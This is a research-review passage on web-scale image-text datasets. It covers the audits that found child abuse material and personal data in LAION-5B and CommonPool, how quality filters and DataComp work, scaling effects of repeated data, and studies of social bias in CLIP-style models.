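The search relied mainly on hash matching. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes for known abuse images, so others can identify the images without viewing them. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, depends on every bit of the file, so resizing the picture changes it completely, whereas a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, depends on how the picture looks, so slightly altered copies still match. Neither type can identify an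 image that isn't on the list.

Thiel described the search in an interview with Hendrix (2023, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*):

1. The team picked images that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe and sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, which fetched and checked them.
2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may view such material, checked the matches.
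3. The team used the vectors in LAION's data to find images similar to the confirmed ones, and sent those to PhotoDNA as well.
4. A classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, looked for abuse images that were on no list. Because such classifiers make errors, C3P checked the images with the highest scores.
5. The team compared the cryptographic hashes in LAION's metadata with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of such material.

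MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that a similarity search starting from 27 confirmed images found 2,773 candidates, of which about 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA recognised 88 of them, but these included only 43 distinct images because some appeared up to eight times.

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the team found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. This is about one suspected instance per 1.8 million pairs. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that the images came from many kinds of website, including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites.

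The true number is probably higher, because about 30% of the web addresses the team checked no longer worked and the search concentrated on images that LAION's classifier had already rated as likely unsafe. Thiel told Hendrix that his gut feeling was two to five times as many, which is an informed guess.

LAION had used CLIP to search for illegal images with a list of words, and Thiel thinks some of the words were badly chosen. "Underaged", for example, is a legal concept that such a model hasn't learned to recognise in images. He also thinks LAION could have caught every known image by working with a child-safety organisation during the crawl. 404 Media reports that as early as 2021, LAION's leaders had discussed in public chats the possibility that their datasets contained CSAM.

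### Re-LAION-5B and what hash lists miss

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford's official publication date. LAION (2024) complains that it learned about the findings from a Bloomberg journalist, although Stanford had known about the images for weeks. It argues that researchers should warn a dataset's owner first, as they do with security flaws, so that the owner can act sooner.

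Public datasets usually come with a record of changes, so simply deleting a few thousand links would have given anyone a list of where to find abuse images. Thiel told Hendrix that his team had found no good way around this and that developers would have to rebuild such datasets more drastically.

On 30 August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B. In early 2023 it had computed hashes of all the images in LAION-5B to protect users in case someone swapped the pictures behind the links. These hashes let it check for matches with hash lists from C3P, Thiel and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British child-protection organisation, without opening any images. It also checked the links against a list of hashed web addresses.

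| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported as confirmed. The matches add up to more than 2,236, presumably because some links matched more than one list.

When LAION made Re-LAION-5B, it removed millions of other links along with the illegal ones to hide which were illegal. The research version leaves out about 65 million pairs that have an unsafe probability above 0.95 and suspicious words in their text. A safer version lowers the cut-off to 0.45 and leaves out about 176 million pairs, including most of the pornography. People with an old copy can delete everything that is missing from the new one without learning which links led to abuse images.

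LAION also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported for possibly exposing private information about children. The organisation had sent 399 links, none of which led to illegal images. LAION could confirm the problem for only some of them, but removed every link that matched.

The IWF's list produced only 18 matches, while C3P's produced over a thousand, so a developer who used only the IWF's list would have missed nearly all of C3P's matches. Hash matching has very few false positives, so a developer can safely delete every match, but finding no matches doesn't mean a dataset is clean.

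The dataset could have contained more than 2,236 links to known abuse images. LAION calls that figure a "strict upper bound" on links to images its partners knew about in July 2024, since many of the links are probably dead. But LAION matched exact files, so it would have missed a resized copy of a known image unless Thiel's search had also found it. Thiel supplied 3,114 hashes and only 1,714 matched, possibly because some files had changed since LAION computed its own hashes. The count also excludes new or unreported images, which are not on any list. LAION says its count refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands of such links, but the count does not rule out Thiel's higher guess, which includes images that the lists would miss.

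Dead links also don't remove abuse material from copies that people made earlier. LAION asked users to delete or clean their copies, but it can't force them to.

### Amazon's detections in training data

Companies can also audit data that outsiders never see. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had detected suspected CSAM in its AI training data and reported it to NCMEC during 2025. Amazon deliberately used an over-inclusive threshold to miss fewer images, so its detections include false positives. The company did not say where the material came from.

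These detections are evidence that the problem isn't limited to open datasets such as LAION-5B. But the number of reports can't be used to calculate a contamination rate, because outsiders don't know how many of the flagged images were CSAM or how many images Amazon scanned. A company that scans more data or uses a lower threshold for flagging will report more images even if its data is no worse than its competitors'. Without information on the images' origin, the reports are also less useful for protecting children, because investigators need to know where an image was posted to find the people responsible or have it taken down.

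### Personal data in CommonPool

Legal images can also harm the people in them. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues looked for personal information in CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl. Researchers released CommonPool in 2023 as part of DataComp, a project for comparing ways to filter training data. They removed images and text that their software flagged as unsafe, and the download program blurs detected faces by default.

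Hong and colleagues audited a random 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million pairs. When they downloaded the sample in April 2025, about a fifth of the links no longer worked. They used software to read any text in the images, then searched this text and the captions for names, identity numbers and keywords. Presidio, a tool that flags possible personal data, often mistook random digits for account numbers, so the researchers checked the flagged material by hand before counting it.

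Auditors found passports, driving licences, US social security numbers, and credit cards with their security codes. They also found children's birth certificates and passports, and a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and condition. In 142 pairs, the text linked a person's full name to their sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity. Some images also carried hidden data from the camera or editing software, including full names and exact locations.

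Hong and colleagues estimated the number of résumés and cover letters in CommonPool from a sample of one thousandth of the dataset. A keyword search of the text in the images found 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 downloaded successfully. After removing illegible documents, obvious fakes and pictures of other things, the team had 805 résumés and cover letters. They then looked for each person online and counted a document only if at least three details, such as a job title or graduation year, matched a public profile or news article, which left 168. Scaling this up to the whole dataset gives an estimate of about 168,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The researchers report the lower figure, "at least 136,000".

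This estimate is conservative because it leaves out real people whose profiles are private and résumés that the keywords missed. The search also focused on English text, so it probably missed many documents in other languages. Some of the résumés give home addresses, disabilities or criminal records, and some name people who had no part in posting them, such as referees and the applicant's children.

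Face blurring protects people only if the detector finds their faces. CommonPool's creators found in testing that their detector missed about 9% of faces. Of the 142 pairs with sensitive details, 139 had images showing faces, but only 119 of these had any face marked for blurring. Hong and colleagues estimate that at least 100 million real faces in CommonPool remain unblurred. Users can also turn the blurring off. The dataset lists the position of each detected face so that it can be blurred, but this also makes it easier to extract the faces.

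Many of the documents were on image-hosting sites, often as copies. In one case, someone had posted a military document on social media with a social security number, apparently their own, and CommonPool included a copy of the image from another site. Deleting the original post would not have removed that copy. People also have to know they are in the dataset before they can ask to be removed.

Whether using these pictures breaks the law depends partly on where the developer operates. European data protection law covers personal information even if it is public, while California's privacy law exempts much of the information that people have made public themselves. Hong and colleagues argue that such exemptions are too broad. Someone who posts a résumé to find a job has agreed to let employers read it, but not necessarily to let companies train models on it.

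### From a dataset's contents to a model's behaviour

These audits are strong evidence for the moral case against raw web data. Distributing links to abuse images helps other people find and copy them, and some of the images appear repeatedly in LAION-5B, which further spreads pictures of the same victims.

The audits are much weaker evidence for the causal claim, partly because developers often train on only part of a dataset. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the CSAM his team found had an unsafe probability above 90%, so a developer who filtered strictly by LAION's scores would have left most of it out. According to Thiel, the developers of the first Stable Diffusion models trained them on a broad part of the dataset that included this material.

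Hong and colleagues cite research in which image generators reproduced more than a thousand of their training images almost exactly, so a model can sometimes reveal a particular person's picture. A model trained on CommonPool won't necessarily reproduce a résumé found there, but copying is more likely when an item is repeated in the training data. Birhane and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 30% of LAION-2B consists of duplicates.

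Removing a kind of content may also have less effect than an audit suggests. The CommonPool paper reports that models trained on pictures with blurred faces could still classify people's race and gender much better than chance. It suggests that the models used clues outside the face, or that the blurring had missed some faces. Hong and colleagues' results make the second explanation more plausible but don't rule out the first.

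Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also warn that an imbalance in a dataset doesn't translate directly into a biased model. They cite earlier work on facial expression recognition, in which having too few people from one group had only modest effects on the results, while stereotyped associations, such as too many angry men, had strong ones. If the same is true of image-text models, LAION-5B's surplus of men may matter less than which words appear with which people.

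Thiel similarly writes that CSAM in the training data probably influences what a model generates, but not necessarily by much, because a model can combine what it learns about children with what it learns about sex. If so, removing all 2,236 links that LAION found might barely reduce a model's ability to produce such images. Leaving out adult pornography, or pictures of children, could have a much larger effect, even though most of those pictures are legal and a CSAM search would not count them.

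## How quality filters work and what they add to accuracy

Developers filter web image-text data mostly to make models more accurate, not to remove the material that auditors look for. The evidence on this kind of filtering is unusually well controlled, because researchers can train the same model on many selections from one pool and compare the scores.

### Four ways of selecting pairs

The simplest quality filter is a threshold on the CLIP score. LAION used a fixed cut-off, while other teams rank all the pairs and keep a fixed share, such as the top 30%.

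An image-text pair can get a high CLIP score only because the caption's words appear in the picture. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, cite earlier findings that many web images match their captions only in this way. A banner that reads "free shipping" fits the caption "free shipping" very well, but a model learns nothing from it about what objects look like. A method called T-MARS therefore covers any text in the picture before computing the score.

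A data filtering network is a contrastive model that a team trains specifically to filter. Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023), in *Data Filtering Networks*, built theirs at Apple and the University of Washington in three steps:

1. They started from a small version of OpenAI's CLIP and trained it on 357 million image-text pairs whose captions people had checked.
2. They trained it further on ImageNet and on two sets of photographs with human-written captions, MS COCO and Flickr30k.
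3. They used it to score the 12.8 billion pairs in CommonPool and kept the top 15%. They called the result DFN-2B.

MetaCLIP selects by caption alone. Fang and colleagues describe it as keyword sampling followed by balancing, based on the procedure that OpenAI used for CLIP. It caps the number of matching captions for each concept on a long list. With OpenAI's limit of 20,000, it would keep 1% of the matches for a concept with 2 million and all of them for a concept with 5,000. The method needs no trained model, so it cannot inherit CLIP's flaws, but it can't check whether a caption fits its image. A picture of a car with the caption "zombie nurse costume" would count as a match for "nurse". A later version, MetaCLIP 2, extends the method to captions in many languages.

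Removing near-duplicates deals with repetition rather than bad captions. A well-captioned photograph that appears on 1,000 websites passes a CLIP filter 1,000 times. LAION compared only web addresses, which misses such copies. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that groups pictures with similar vectors and then looks for near-duplicates within each group. Grouping makes the search practical. A billion pictures form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs of pictures, but if they are split into 50,000 equal groups, only about 10¹³ of these pairs are in the same group.

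### The DataComp benchmark

Teams that use different filters usually also use different models and amounts of computing power, so a better score doesn't show whose data was better. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) keeps everything except the data the same. Participants choose image-text pairs from CommonPool, or bring their own data in a separate track. They then train a contrastive model with the same code and settings as everyone else, and test it on 38 classification and retrieval tasks without further training.

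The benchmark also fixes the number of training examples, counting repeats. At the largest of its four scales, this number is 12.8 billion. Training on the whole pool uses each pair once, while training on a subset of 1.4 billion pairs uses each about nine times. One run at this scale takes 81 hours on 512 graphics processors (GPUs). At the smallest scale, with 12.8 million pairs, a run takes four hours on one GPU.

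The table gives results at the largest scale, where all the models have the same design. ImageNet accuracy is the share of test images the model labels correctly, choosing from 1,000 labels.

| Selection from CommonPool | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy | Retrieval score | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| LAION's rules | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 62.0 | 63.6 |
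| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 58.8 | 65.0 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score that also resemble ImageNet | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 60.8 | 66.3 |
| Data filtering network (DFN-2B) | 1.9 billion | 81.4% | 64.9 | 66.9 |

The best selection in the original study, DataComp-1B, raised ImageNet accuracy by 6.9 percentage points while discarding 89% of the pool. Training on OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs with the same computing budget had given 75.5%. The smaller dataset size doesn't explain the gain, because random subsets never did better than larger ones. But the ranking depends on the task, and LAION's rules beat DataComp-1B at retrieval (matching pictures to captions).

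DFN-2B was better again, by 2.2 points on ImageNet but only 0.6 on the average. Fang and colleagues then used their network to filter a pool of 42 billion images and trained a larger model on the result, which reached 84.4% on ImageNet. They list a MetaCLIP model of the same size at 80.5%, but it used smaller images, so the difference isn't due to the data alone.

### What makes a good filter

A model that classifies pictures well isn't necessarily a good filter. Fang and colleagues found that a model about 30% less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet could select equally good training data. A filter's usefulness depended on the data it was trained on. To test this, they replaced a growing share of 10 million pairs from Conceptual 12M with unfiltered pairs. They trained a filter on each mixture, used it to select from a separate pool, and trained a new model on the selection. The filters'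 accuracy fell gradually as the unfiltered share grew, but their usefulness for filtering dropped as soon as the mixture contained even a small share of unfiltered pairs. The data they selected was then only slightly better than unselected data.

Automated filtering of web-scale data still depends on a much smaller, carefully selected dataset. The 357 million checked pairs used to train the filter behind DFN-2B are not public, but a filter trained on three public datasets did slightly better than OpenAI's CLIP used as a filter. At DataComp's second-smallest scale, a model trained on the data it selected reached 30.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 28.5% for CLIP's selection. Scoring also takes little compute, since training the filter network took less than a fiftieth of the compute used to train the final model.

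Newer filters can output explanations with their scores. In *Trust the Model*, Toibazar, Al-Badawi and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate 5,000 image-text pairs from 1 to 10 with an explanation, checked the ratings by hand, and trained a small open model to imitate them. They used that model to rate 20,000 other pairs and kept the roughly 3,500 that scored 9 or 10. They then trained one captioning model on the selected pairs and another on all 20,000. Gemini rated the caption from the model trained on selected pairs better 59.4% of the time on 500 new pictures.

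With 500 pictures, that preference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the study used Gemini both to train the filter and to judge the results, so the test may partly measure agreement with Gemini. Toibazar and colleagues also note that the unfiltered data won in over 40% of cases, and suggest that strict filtering discards useful variety.

### Why the best filter depends on the training budget

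A strict filter leaves fewer pairs, so a long training run repeats each one many times. Goyal, Maini and colleagues studied this with a pool of 128 million pairs from DataComp, comparing the whole pool with the 10% that pass a filter like LAION's. When training used 128 million examples, the model trained on filtered data scored 7.5 percentage points higher, averaged over 18 tasks. The lead shrank with longer training, and beyond about 450 million examples the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times, while the model trained on the whole pool had seen each pair between three and four times.

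They describe the effect with a formula for the model's error after k passes through a dataset:

$$\text{error}=d+a\,N^{b_1}\times 2^{b_2}\times\left(\tfrac{3}{2}\right)^{b_3}\times\cdots\times\left(\tfrac{k}{k-1}\right)^{b_k},\qquad b_j=b\times 2^{-(j-1)/\tau}$$

N is the number of pairs the model sees in one pass. Each later factor reflects the growth in the number of examples seen, such as 3/2 when the third pass brings the total from 2N to 3N. The exponent b, which is negative, measures how useful the data is on the first pass, and a more negative b means the error falls faster. The half-life τ is the number of passes after which b shrinks to half its value. The constant a sets the scale, and d is the error that would remain however long the model trained.

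When pairs were ranked with T-MARS, b was −0.18 for the best tenth of the pool, −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth and −0.14 for web data overall (a more negative b means more useful data). After four passes, the best tenth was less useful than the fourth-best tenth had been on its first pass.

Suppose a developer can choose between a clean set of 10 million pairs, with b at −0.18, and a noisy set of 100 million, with b at −0.14. The values of b come from the study, and the rest of the example is invented. N is in millions, a is 1 and d is 0. The clean set has a half-life of 4 passes. The noisy set has a half-life of 40, because under the study's rule the half-life is proportional to the size of the pool.

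With a small budget of 20 million examples, the clean set gives a lower error than the noisy set. The model can train on the clean set twice. The first pass brings the error to 10^(−0.18), or 0.661. On the second pass b weakens to −0.151, which multiplies the error by 2^(−0.151), or 0.900, and brings it to 0.595. With the noisy set, the model trains once on 20 million different pairs, and the error is 20^(−0.14), or 0.657.

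With a training budget of 400 million examples, the model sees the clean set 40 times. The fifth pass still reduces the error by 2%, but the tenth reduces it by only 0.4%, and later passes barely reduce it at all. The model sees the noisy set four times, and each pass helps.

| Training budget | Error with the clean set | Error with the noisy set |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million examples | 0.595 (2 passes) | 0.657 (a fifth of a pass) |
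| 400 million examples | 0.509 (40 passes) | 0.435 (4 passes) |

A developer can loosen the filter gradually as the training budget grows. The formula predicts that ImageNet accuracy will be highest with the top 10% of this pool for budgets up to about 100 million examples, the top 20% from there to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. The researchers trained models on these mixtures, and the results fit the predictions well.

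Nicolicioiu and colleagues found the same reversal with a pool of 11.5 million pairs. After 12.8 million training examples, a model trained on the top 30% by CLIP score averaged 15.8 over DataComp's 38 tasks, while one trained on the whole pool averaged 13.5. After eight times as many examples, the model trained on the filtered set averaged 17.3, and the one trained on the whole pool averaged 19.0.

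These results are consistent with the DataComp table, where the model sees even the smallest selection only about ten times. They also don't mean that every filter stops helping after 35 passes. Goyal, Maini and colleagues expect the reversal to come later with a larger pool, because a contrastive model learns from comparisons between pairs, and ten times as many pairs allow a hundred times as many comparisons. But they haven't established that b and τ stay the same when a pool grows a hundredfold.

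### Results from 2026

Nicolicioiu and colleagues tried to filter without any pretrained model, checked captions or outside data. Their method, self-filtering, starts by training a new model on the whole pool. The model then scores every pair, and the 30% with the highest scores get twice the weight in the next round, so they make up about 46% of the training mixture. The same model continues training on the new mixture, and the cycle repeats eight times. The method never removes a pair, so one that scores badly early on can still rise later.

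| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 9.0% | 19.0 ± 1.1 |
| Top 30% by OpenAI's CLIP | 7.3% | 17.3 ± 0.9 |
| Whole pool, with the top 30% by OpenAI's CLIP added again | 9.8% | 19.6 ± 1.1 |
| Self-filtering, 30% | 9.6% | 19.2 ± 1.1 |
| New model trained on the final self-filtered mixture | 9.9% | 19.7 ± 0.9 |

Accuracy is low throughout because the pool is so small. The gain on ImageNet is clear, since scores there varied by only about 0.1 points between repeated runs. The gains in the average score are smaller than the variation between runs, so they could be noise. The more useful result is that a model trained from scratch was about as good at selecting data as OpenAI's much more expensive CLIP. The tests used pools of up to 128 million pairs, about a hundredth of CommonPool, and the comparison leaves out the time spent scoring the pairs.

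Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026) make a larger claim in *20/20 Vision Language Models*. They work for DatologyAI, a data-curation company, and tested the company's own pipeline, so they have a commercial interest in the result. Each of their models joins an existing image encoder to an existing language model and learns to write answers to questions about pictures, unlike a contrastive model.

The experiment started with about 10 million examples from MAmmoTH-VL, an open collection of pictures with questions, answers and descriptions. Two models of the same design trained on equal amounts of data, one on the original examples and the other on a version processed by the pipeline. At 2 billion parameters, the model trained on the processed data averaged 65.5% over 20 public tests, compared with 53.8% for the other, a gain of 11.7 points. The gain was 13.0 points for a model half that size and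 14.0 points for one twice that size.

Much of the gain came from the four tests of grounding, which means locating a described object in a picture. The average gain on the other 16 tests works out to about 6 points. Scores also rose on all nine tests that played no part in designing the pipeline, by an average of 7.2 points.

The experiment is weaker evidence about filtering, because it measures the combined effect of all the pipeline's changes. The pipeline removes duplicates, filters examples, changes the mixture, and adds synthetic examples, including some written for particular skills. MAmmoTH-VL is also far from raw web data, because other researchers had already collected it from existing datasets and used models to rewrite many of the answers.

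### What "quality" measures

In all of these studies, good data means data that raises scores on accuracy tests. The filter behind DataComp-1B, for example, sorted the pictures into 100,000 groups and kept only the groups closest to a training picture from ImageNet, which is also one of the tests. The data filtering network was trained on ImageNet too. In a trial at DataComp's second-largest scale, adding ImageNet and the two captioned sets raised ImageNet accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8%, but raised the average over all tasks only from 55.0 to 56.0. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to optimise directly for dataset quality, so they rely on weak proxies such as how well a caption fits its picture.

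None of these criteria penalises stereotypes or abusive pictures, and both can pass a CLIP filter if the captions fit. DataComp includes two fairness tasks but keeps them separate from the 38 main tasks used to rank datasets. On the fairness tasks, Gadre and colleagues found demographic biases in how their models classified faces. Some of the outside datasets they tried could increase the risk of misclassification, but outside data often improved accuracy on the main tasks.

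DataComp also can't show what happens when a developer removes unsafe material, because its creators had already removed that material from the "unfiltered" pool. They discarded about 19% of the pairs they downloaded because software flagged the picture or the text as unsafe. Every model in the comparison, including the one with no filter, trained on what was left. Goyal, Maini and colleagues drew their data from the same pool, as did Nicolicioiu and colleagues.

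Two of the newer studies touch on safety, but neither tests it. Toibazar and colleagues write that their filter considers safety, but they measure only how well captions fit the images and how fluent they are. Joshi and colleagues report that curation made their model more honest, meaning less likely to describe things that aren't in the picture. They base this on 15 questions, of which the curated model won seven, lost four and tied four. They also counted how often models refused harmless requests, but that doesn't measure how the models respond to harmful ones.

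Researchers disagree about whether quality filters are neutral. Goyal, Maini and colleagues write that CLIP and T-MARS filtering are designed to be neutral and don't inherently introduce bias. Nicolicioiu and colleagues, like LAION's team, think a filter passes on its own biases. They cite evidence that OpenAI's CLIP does worse on subjects that became common after its training, such as Covid-19, so a filter that uses it may discard good pictures of them. The second view is better supported, since a designer's intentions don't determine what a filter removes. Accuracy scores can't show whether CLIP filtering also removes some groups of people more than others, or makes the resulting models more biased. That requires separate tests of bias, such as those in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), which covers models trained on the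 DFN datasets.

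## Comparisons of released models trained on different data

Benchmarks for quality filters mostly measure accuracy, but many models trained on differently filtered data are public, so other researchers can test them for bias. OpenCLIP, an open-source project, hosts more than a hundred contrastive models from different teams. A researcher can give them all the same bias test and check whether the scores vary with the training data. This costs far less than training new models, but the researcher has to accept the combinations of data, size and training method that the developers chose.

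### Embedding association tests

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues tested 131 models in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. They used embedding association tests, which are adapted from a psychological test. In the original test, people sort words and pictures into categories, and faster sorting counts as a stronger association. The version for models uses the cosine similarity between two vectors instead of sorting speed.

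Each test needs four sets of words or pictures. X and Y represent two groups, such as women and men, and A and B are pleasant and unpleasant things. For each item w in X or Y, the researchers calculate how much closer it is to the pleasant set than to the unpleasant one:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' average s, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the items:

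$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

Here is an invented example with two pictures of women and two of men.

| Picture | Average similarity to pleasant words | Average similarity to unpleasant words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Woman 2 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Man 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
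| Man 2 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

The women average 0.03 and the men 0.01, a difference of 0.02. The sample standard deviation of the four values is 0.0163, so d is 1.22. If every s were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.22, because d measures how cleanly the model separates the groups, not how far apart it puts them. When the groups are the same size, d can't exceed 2.

The tests compare flowers with insects, musical instruments with weapons, European Americans with African Americans, young people with old people, and women with men. A positive d means the model associates the first of each pair more strongly with pleasantness, as people usually do. There are 26 tests in all because some use pictures and others use names or other words for the groups, and the pleasant and unpleasant things also appear as either pictures or words.

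Ghate and colleagues took the pleasant and unpleasant words and pictures from collections that people had rated. The pleasant pictures include lakes and dogs, and the unpleasant ones include fires and dead bodies. Some items may also have associations with gender or race. The unpleasant words include "murderer" and "terrorist", which a model might link to men because most news stories about murderers concern men. Two of the 25 unpleasant pictures show Ku Klux Klan rallies, which could affect the race tests in either direction.

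### What predicted the scores of 131 models

The models covered 55 architectures, ranged from 102 million to 5 billion parameters, and were trained on 26 datasets. Running 26 tests on each model gave 3,406 values of d, of which 79% were positive. Ghate and colleagues then fitted a regression to estimate how d changes with the dataset, dataset size, architecture and number of parameters, holding the other factors constant. They grouped related datasets into families and compared each family with Conceptual 12M, which they expected to produce the least bias.

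| Dataset family | Difference in d from Conceptual 12M | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data Filtering Networks (DFN) | 0.608 | 0.380 to 0.835 |
| CommonPool | 0.399 | 0.191 to 0.608 |
| WebLI | 0.387 | 0.149 to 0.625 |
| DataComp | 0.360 | 0.149 to 0.571 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 0.351 | 0.161 to 0.541 |
| LAION | 0.333 | 0.125 to 0.541 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.314 | 0.096 to 0.532 |

Architecture and number of parameters had no significant effect. Neither did dataset size at the researchers' 1% threshold, but larger datasets were associated with slightly higher scores (p = 0.037). This association would be significant at the more common 5% threshold.

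They conclude that filters designed to raise accuracy tend to increase bias, and that neural-network filters, such as DFN's, increase it most. The table only weakly supports this. DFN has the highest estimate, but its interval overlaps with those of all the other families listed. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because the regression has no term for the individual model and so treats 26 scores from one model as independent evidence. LAION and MetaCLIP have almost the same estimate, although LAION was filtered by CLIP score and MetaCLIP balances captions.

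The comparison also lacks a raw dataset as a baseline, since the researchers count even the versions of CommonPool as filtered. Conceptual 12M, which has the lowest scores, is one of the most heavily selected datasets. Ghate and colleagues suggest that its placeholder for people's names may have reduced bias. The placeholder may also have made the tests less able to detect bias, because eight of the 26 represent groups by people's names, and a model that has rarely seen names can't have strong associations with them, whatever it has learned from pictures of people.

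### Whether the pattern holds for social groups

Eight of the 26 tests don't involve people. A stronger association of pleasantness with flowers than with insects is harmless, and may only mean that the model recognises both well. The researchers also compared d with accuracy on 35 tasks.

| Comparison | Tests | Average d | Standard deviation | Significant correlations with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
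| Flowers and insects | 4 | 1.34 | 0.45 | 0.44 to 0.69 |
| Instruments and weapons | 4 | 1.49 | 0.39 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Race | 8 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.35, in tests that use only pictures |
| Gender | 6 | 0.36 | 0.46 | −0.51 and −0.27, in two of four formats |
| Age | 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | None reported |

More accurate models score higher on flowers and weapons, and DFN's models are among the most accurate, so part of DFN's coefficient could reflect better recognition rather than social bias.

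The eight tests without people are unlikely to explain the whole coefficient. Every model took all 26 tests, so the coefficient is roughly an average over them. If DFN's models differed from Conceptual 12M's only on those eight, they would have to score 0.608 × 26/8, or almost 2 points, higher on them. Since d can't exceed 2, the Conceptual 12M models would have to show practically no link between flowers and pleasantness. The tests on people probably contribute something, but the study has no regression for them alone, so it doesn't show how much they contribute or for which groups.

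A second problem affects only the tests on people. The regression counts any rise in d as more bias, but a negative d is also a bias, in favour of the other group. If one model scores −0.6 on age and another scores 0, the regression treats the second as 0.6 more biased, although it is neutral. Average scores for race and age were in fact negative when the tests matched pictures of people with words. A regression on the distance of d from zero would avoid the problem.

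The study is therefore good evidence that models trained on different datasets differ in how strongly they associate things with pleasantness, but weak evidence that quality filtering makes models more prejudiced. It did not test associations with occupations, so it doesn't show whether filtering strengthens the link between women and nursing.

### "Criminal" labels after training on more data

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, compared only models of the same design trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B. They tested 14 released versions on photographs from the Chicago Face Database of 597 people who had consented, been paid and stated their own race and gender. Everyone pictured wears the same grey T-shirt and has a neutral expression, so neither can explain differences between groups.

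For each photograph, the model chose the best match from eight labels: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". OpenAI had used the last seven in an earlier test of CLIP. The table gives the share of men whom each model labelled "criminal", first after training on LAION-400M and then on LAION-2B. In the models' names, B is the base size, with about 150 million parameters, and L is a larger size, with 428 million. The number is the width in pixels of the squares the model divides a picture into.

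| Model | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 99% → 80% | 98% → 51% | 89% → 33% | 89% → 10% |
| ViT-B/16 | 89% → 49% | 84% → 38% | 63% → 27% | 42% → 10% |
| ViT-L/14 | 12% → 77% | 2% → 71% | 8% → 61% | 0% → 29% |

The larger dataset was associated with fewer "criminal" labels for every group of men in the two smaller models, but with far more in the large model. Testing only the smaller models would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion from testing only the large one.

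For ViT-B/32, training on the larger dataset reduced how often the model labelled men criminals, but widened the gap between Black and White men from 10 to 46 percentage points. The gap was small with the smaller dataset because the model labelled almost all men criminals. With the larger dataset, the rates fell for both groups, but much further for White men.

In the large model, the "criminal" label for Black men mostly replaced another insulting label, "suspicious person". The first rose by about 65 points and the second fell by about as much, while the share labelled "human being" barely changed. For White women, by contrast, the "human being" label fell by 56 points, and both insulting labels became more common.

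Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that other labels or sentence templates could easily reverse their results, and that batch size and training length probably affected them. They still attribute the harm directly to the larger dataset. But LAION also lowered its CLIP threshold, which is another possible cause of both the harm and the rise in the Hate Content Rate.

### CLIP compared with OpenCLIP

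OpenAI's CLIP and models trained on LAION-400M learned from about the same amount of data, taken from different sources. *A Comprehensive Social Bias Audit of Contrastive Vision–Language Models* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compares them for a small and a large model design, using 10,954 portraits from the FairFace dataset and 4,934 from PATA, a set of face images made for testing bias.

They measured skew, the difference between two groups' rates divided by the smaller rate. If a model labels 4% of men and 1% of women as criminals, the skew is 3. If the rates are 40% and 30%, the skew is only 0.33, although the gap in percentage points is larger and far more people get the label. The table gives the skew for crime-related labels.

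| Portraits and model | Gender skew, OpenAI's data | Gender skew, LAION-400M | Race skew, OpenAI's data | Race skew, LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, ViT-B/32 | 1.19 | 0.45 | 1.81 | 1.64 |
| FairFace, ViT-L/14 | 0.23 | 2.18 | 5.28 | 2.76 |
| PATA, ViT-B/32 | 1.09 | 1.86 | 3.59 | 0.69 |
| PATA, ViT-L/14 | 0.20 | 3.10 | 1.54 | 2.18 |

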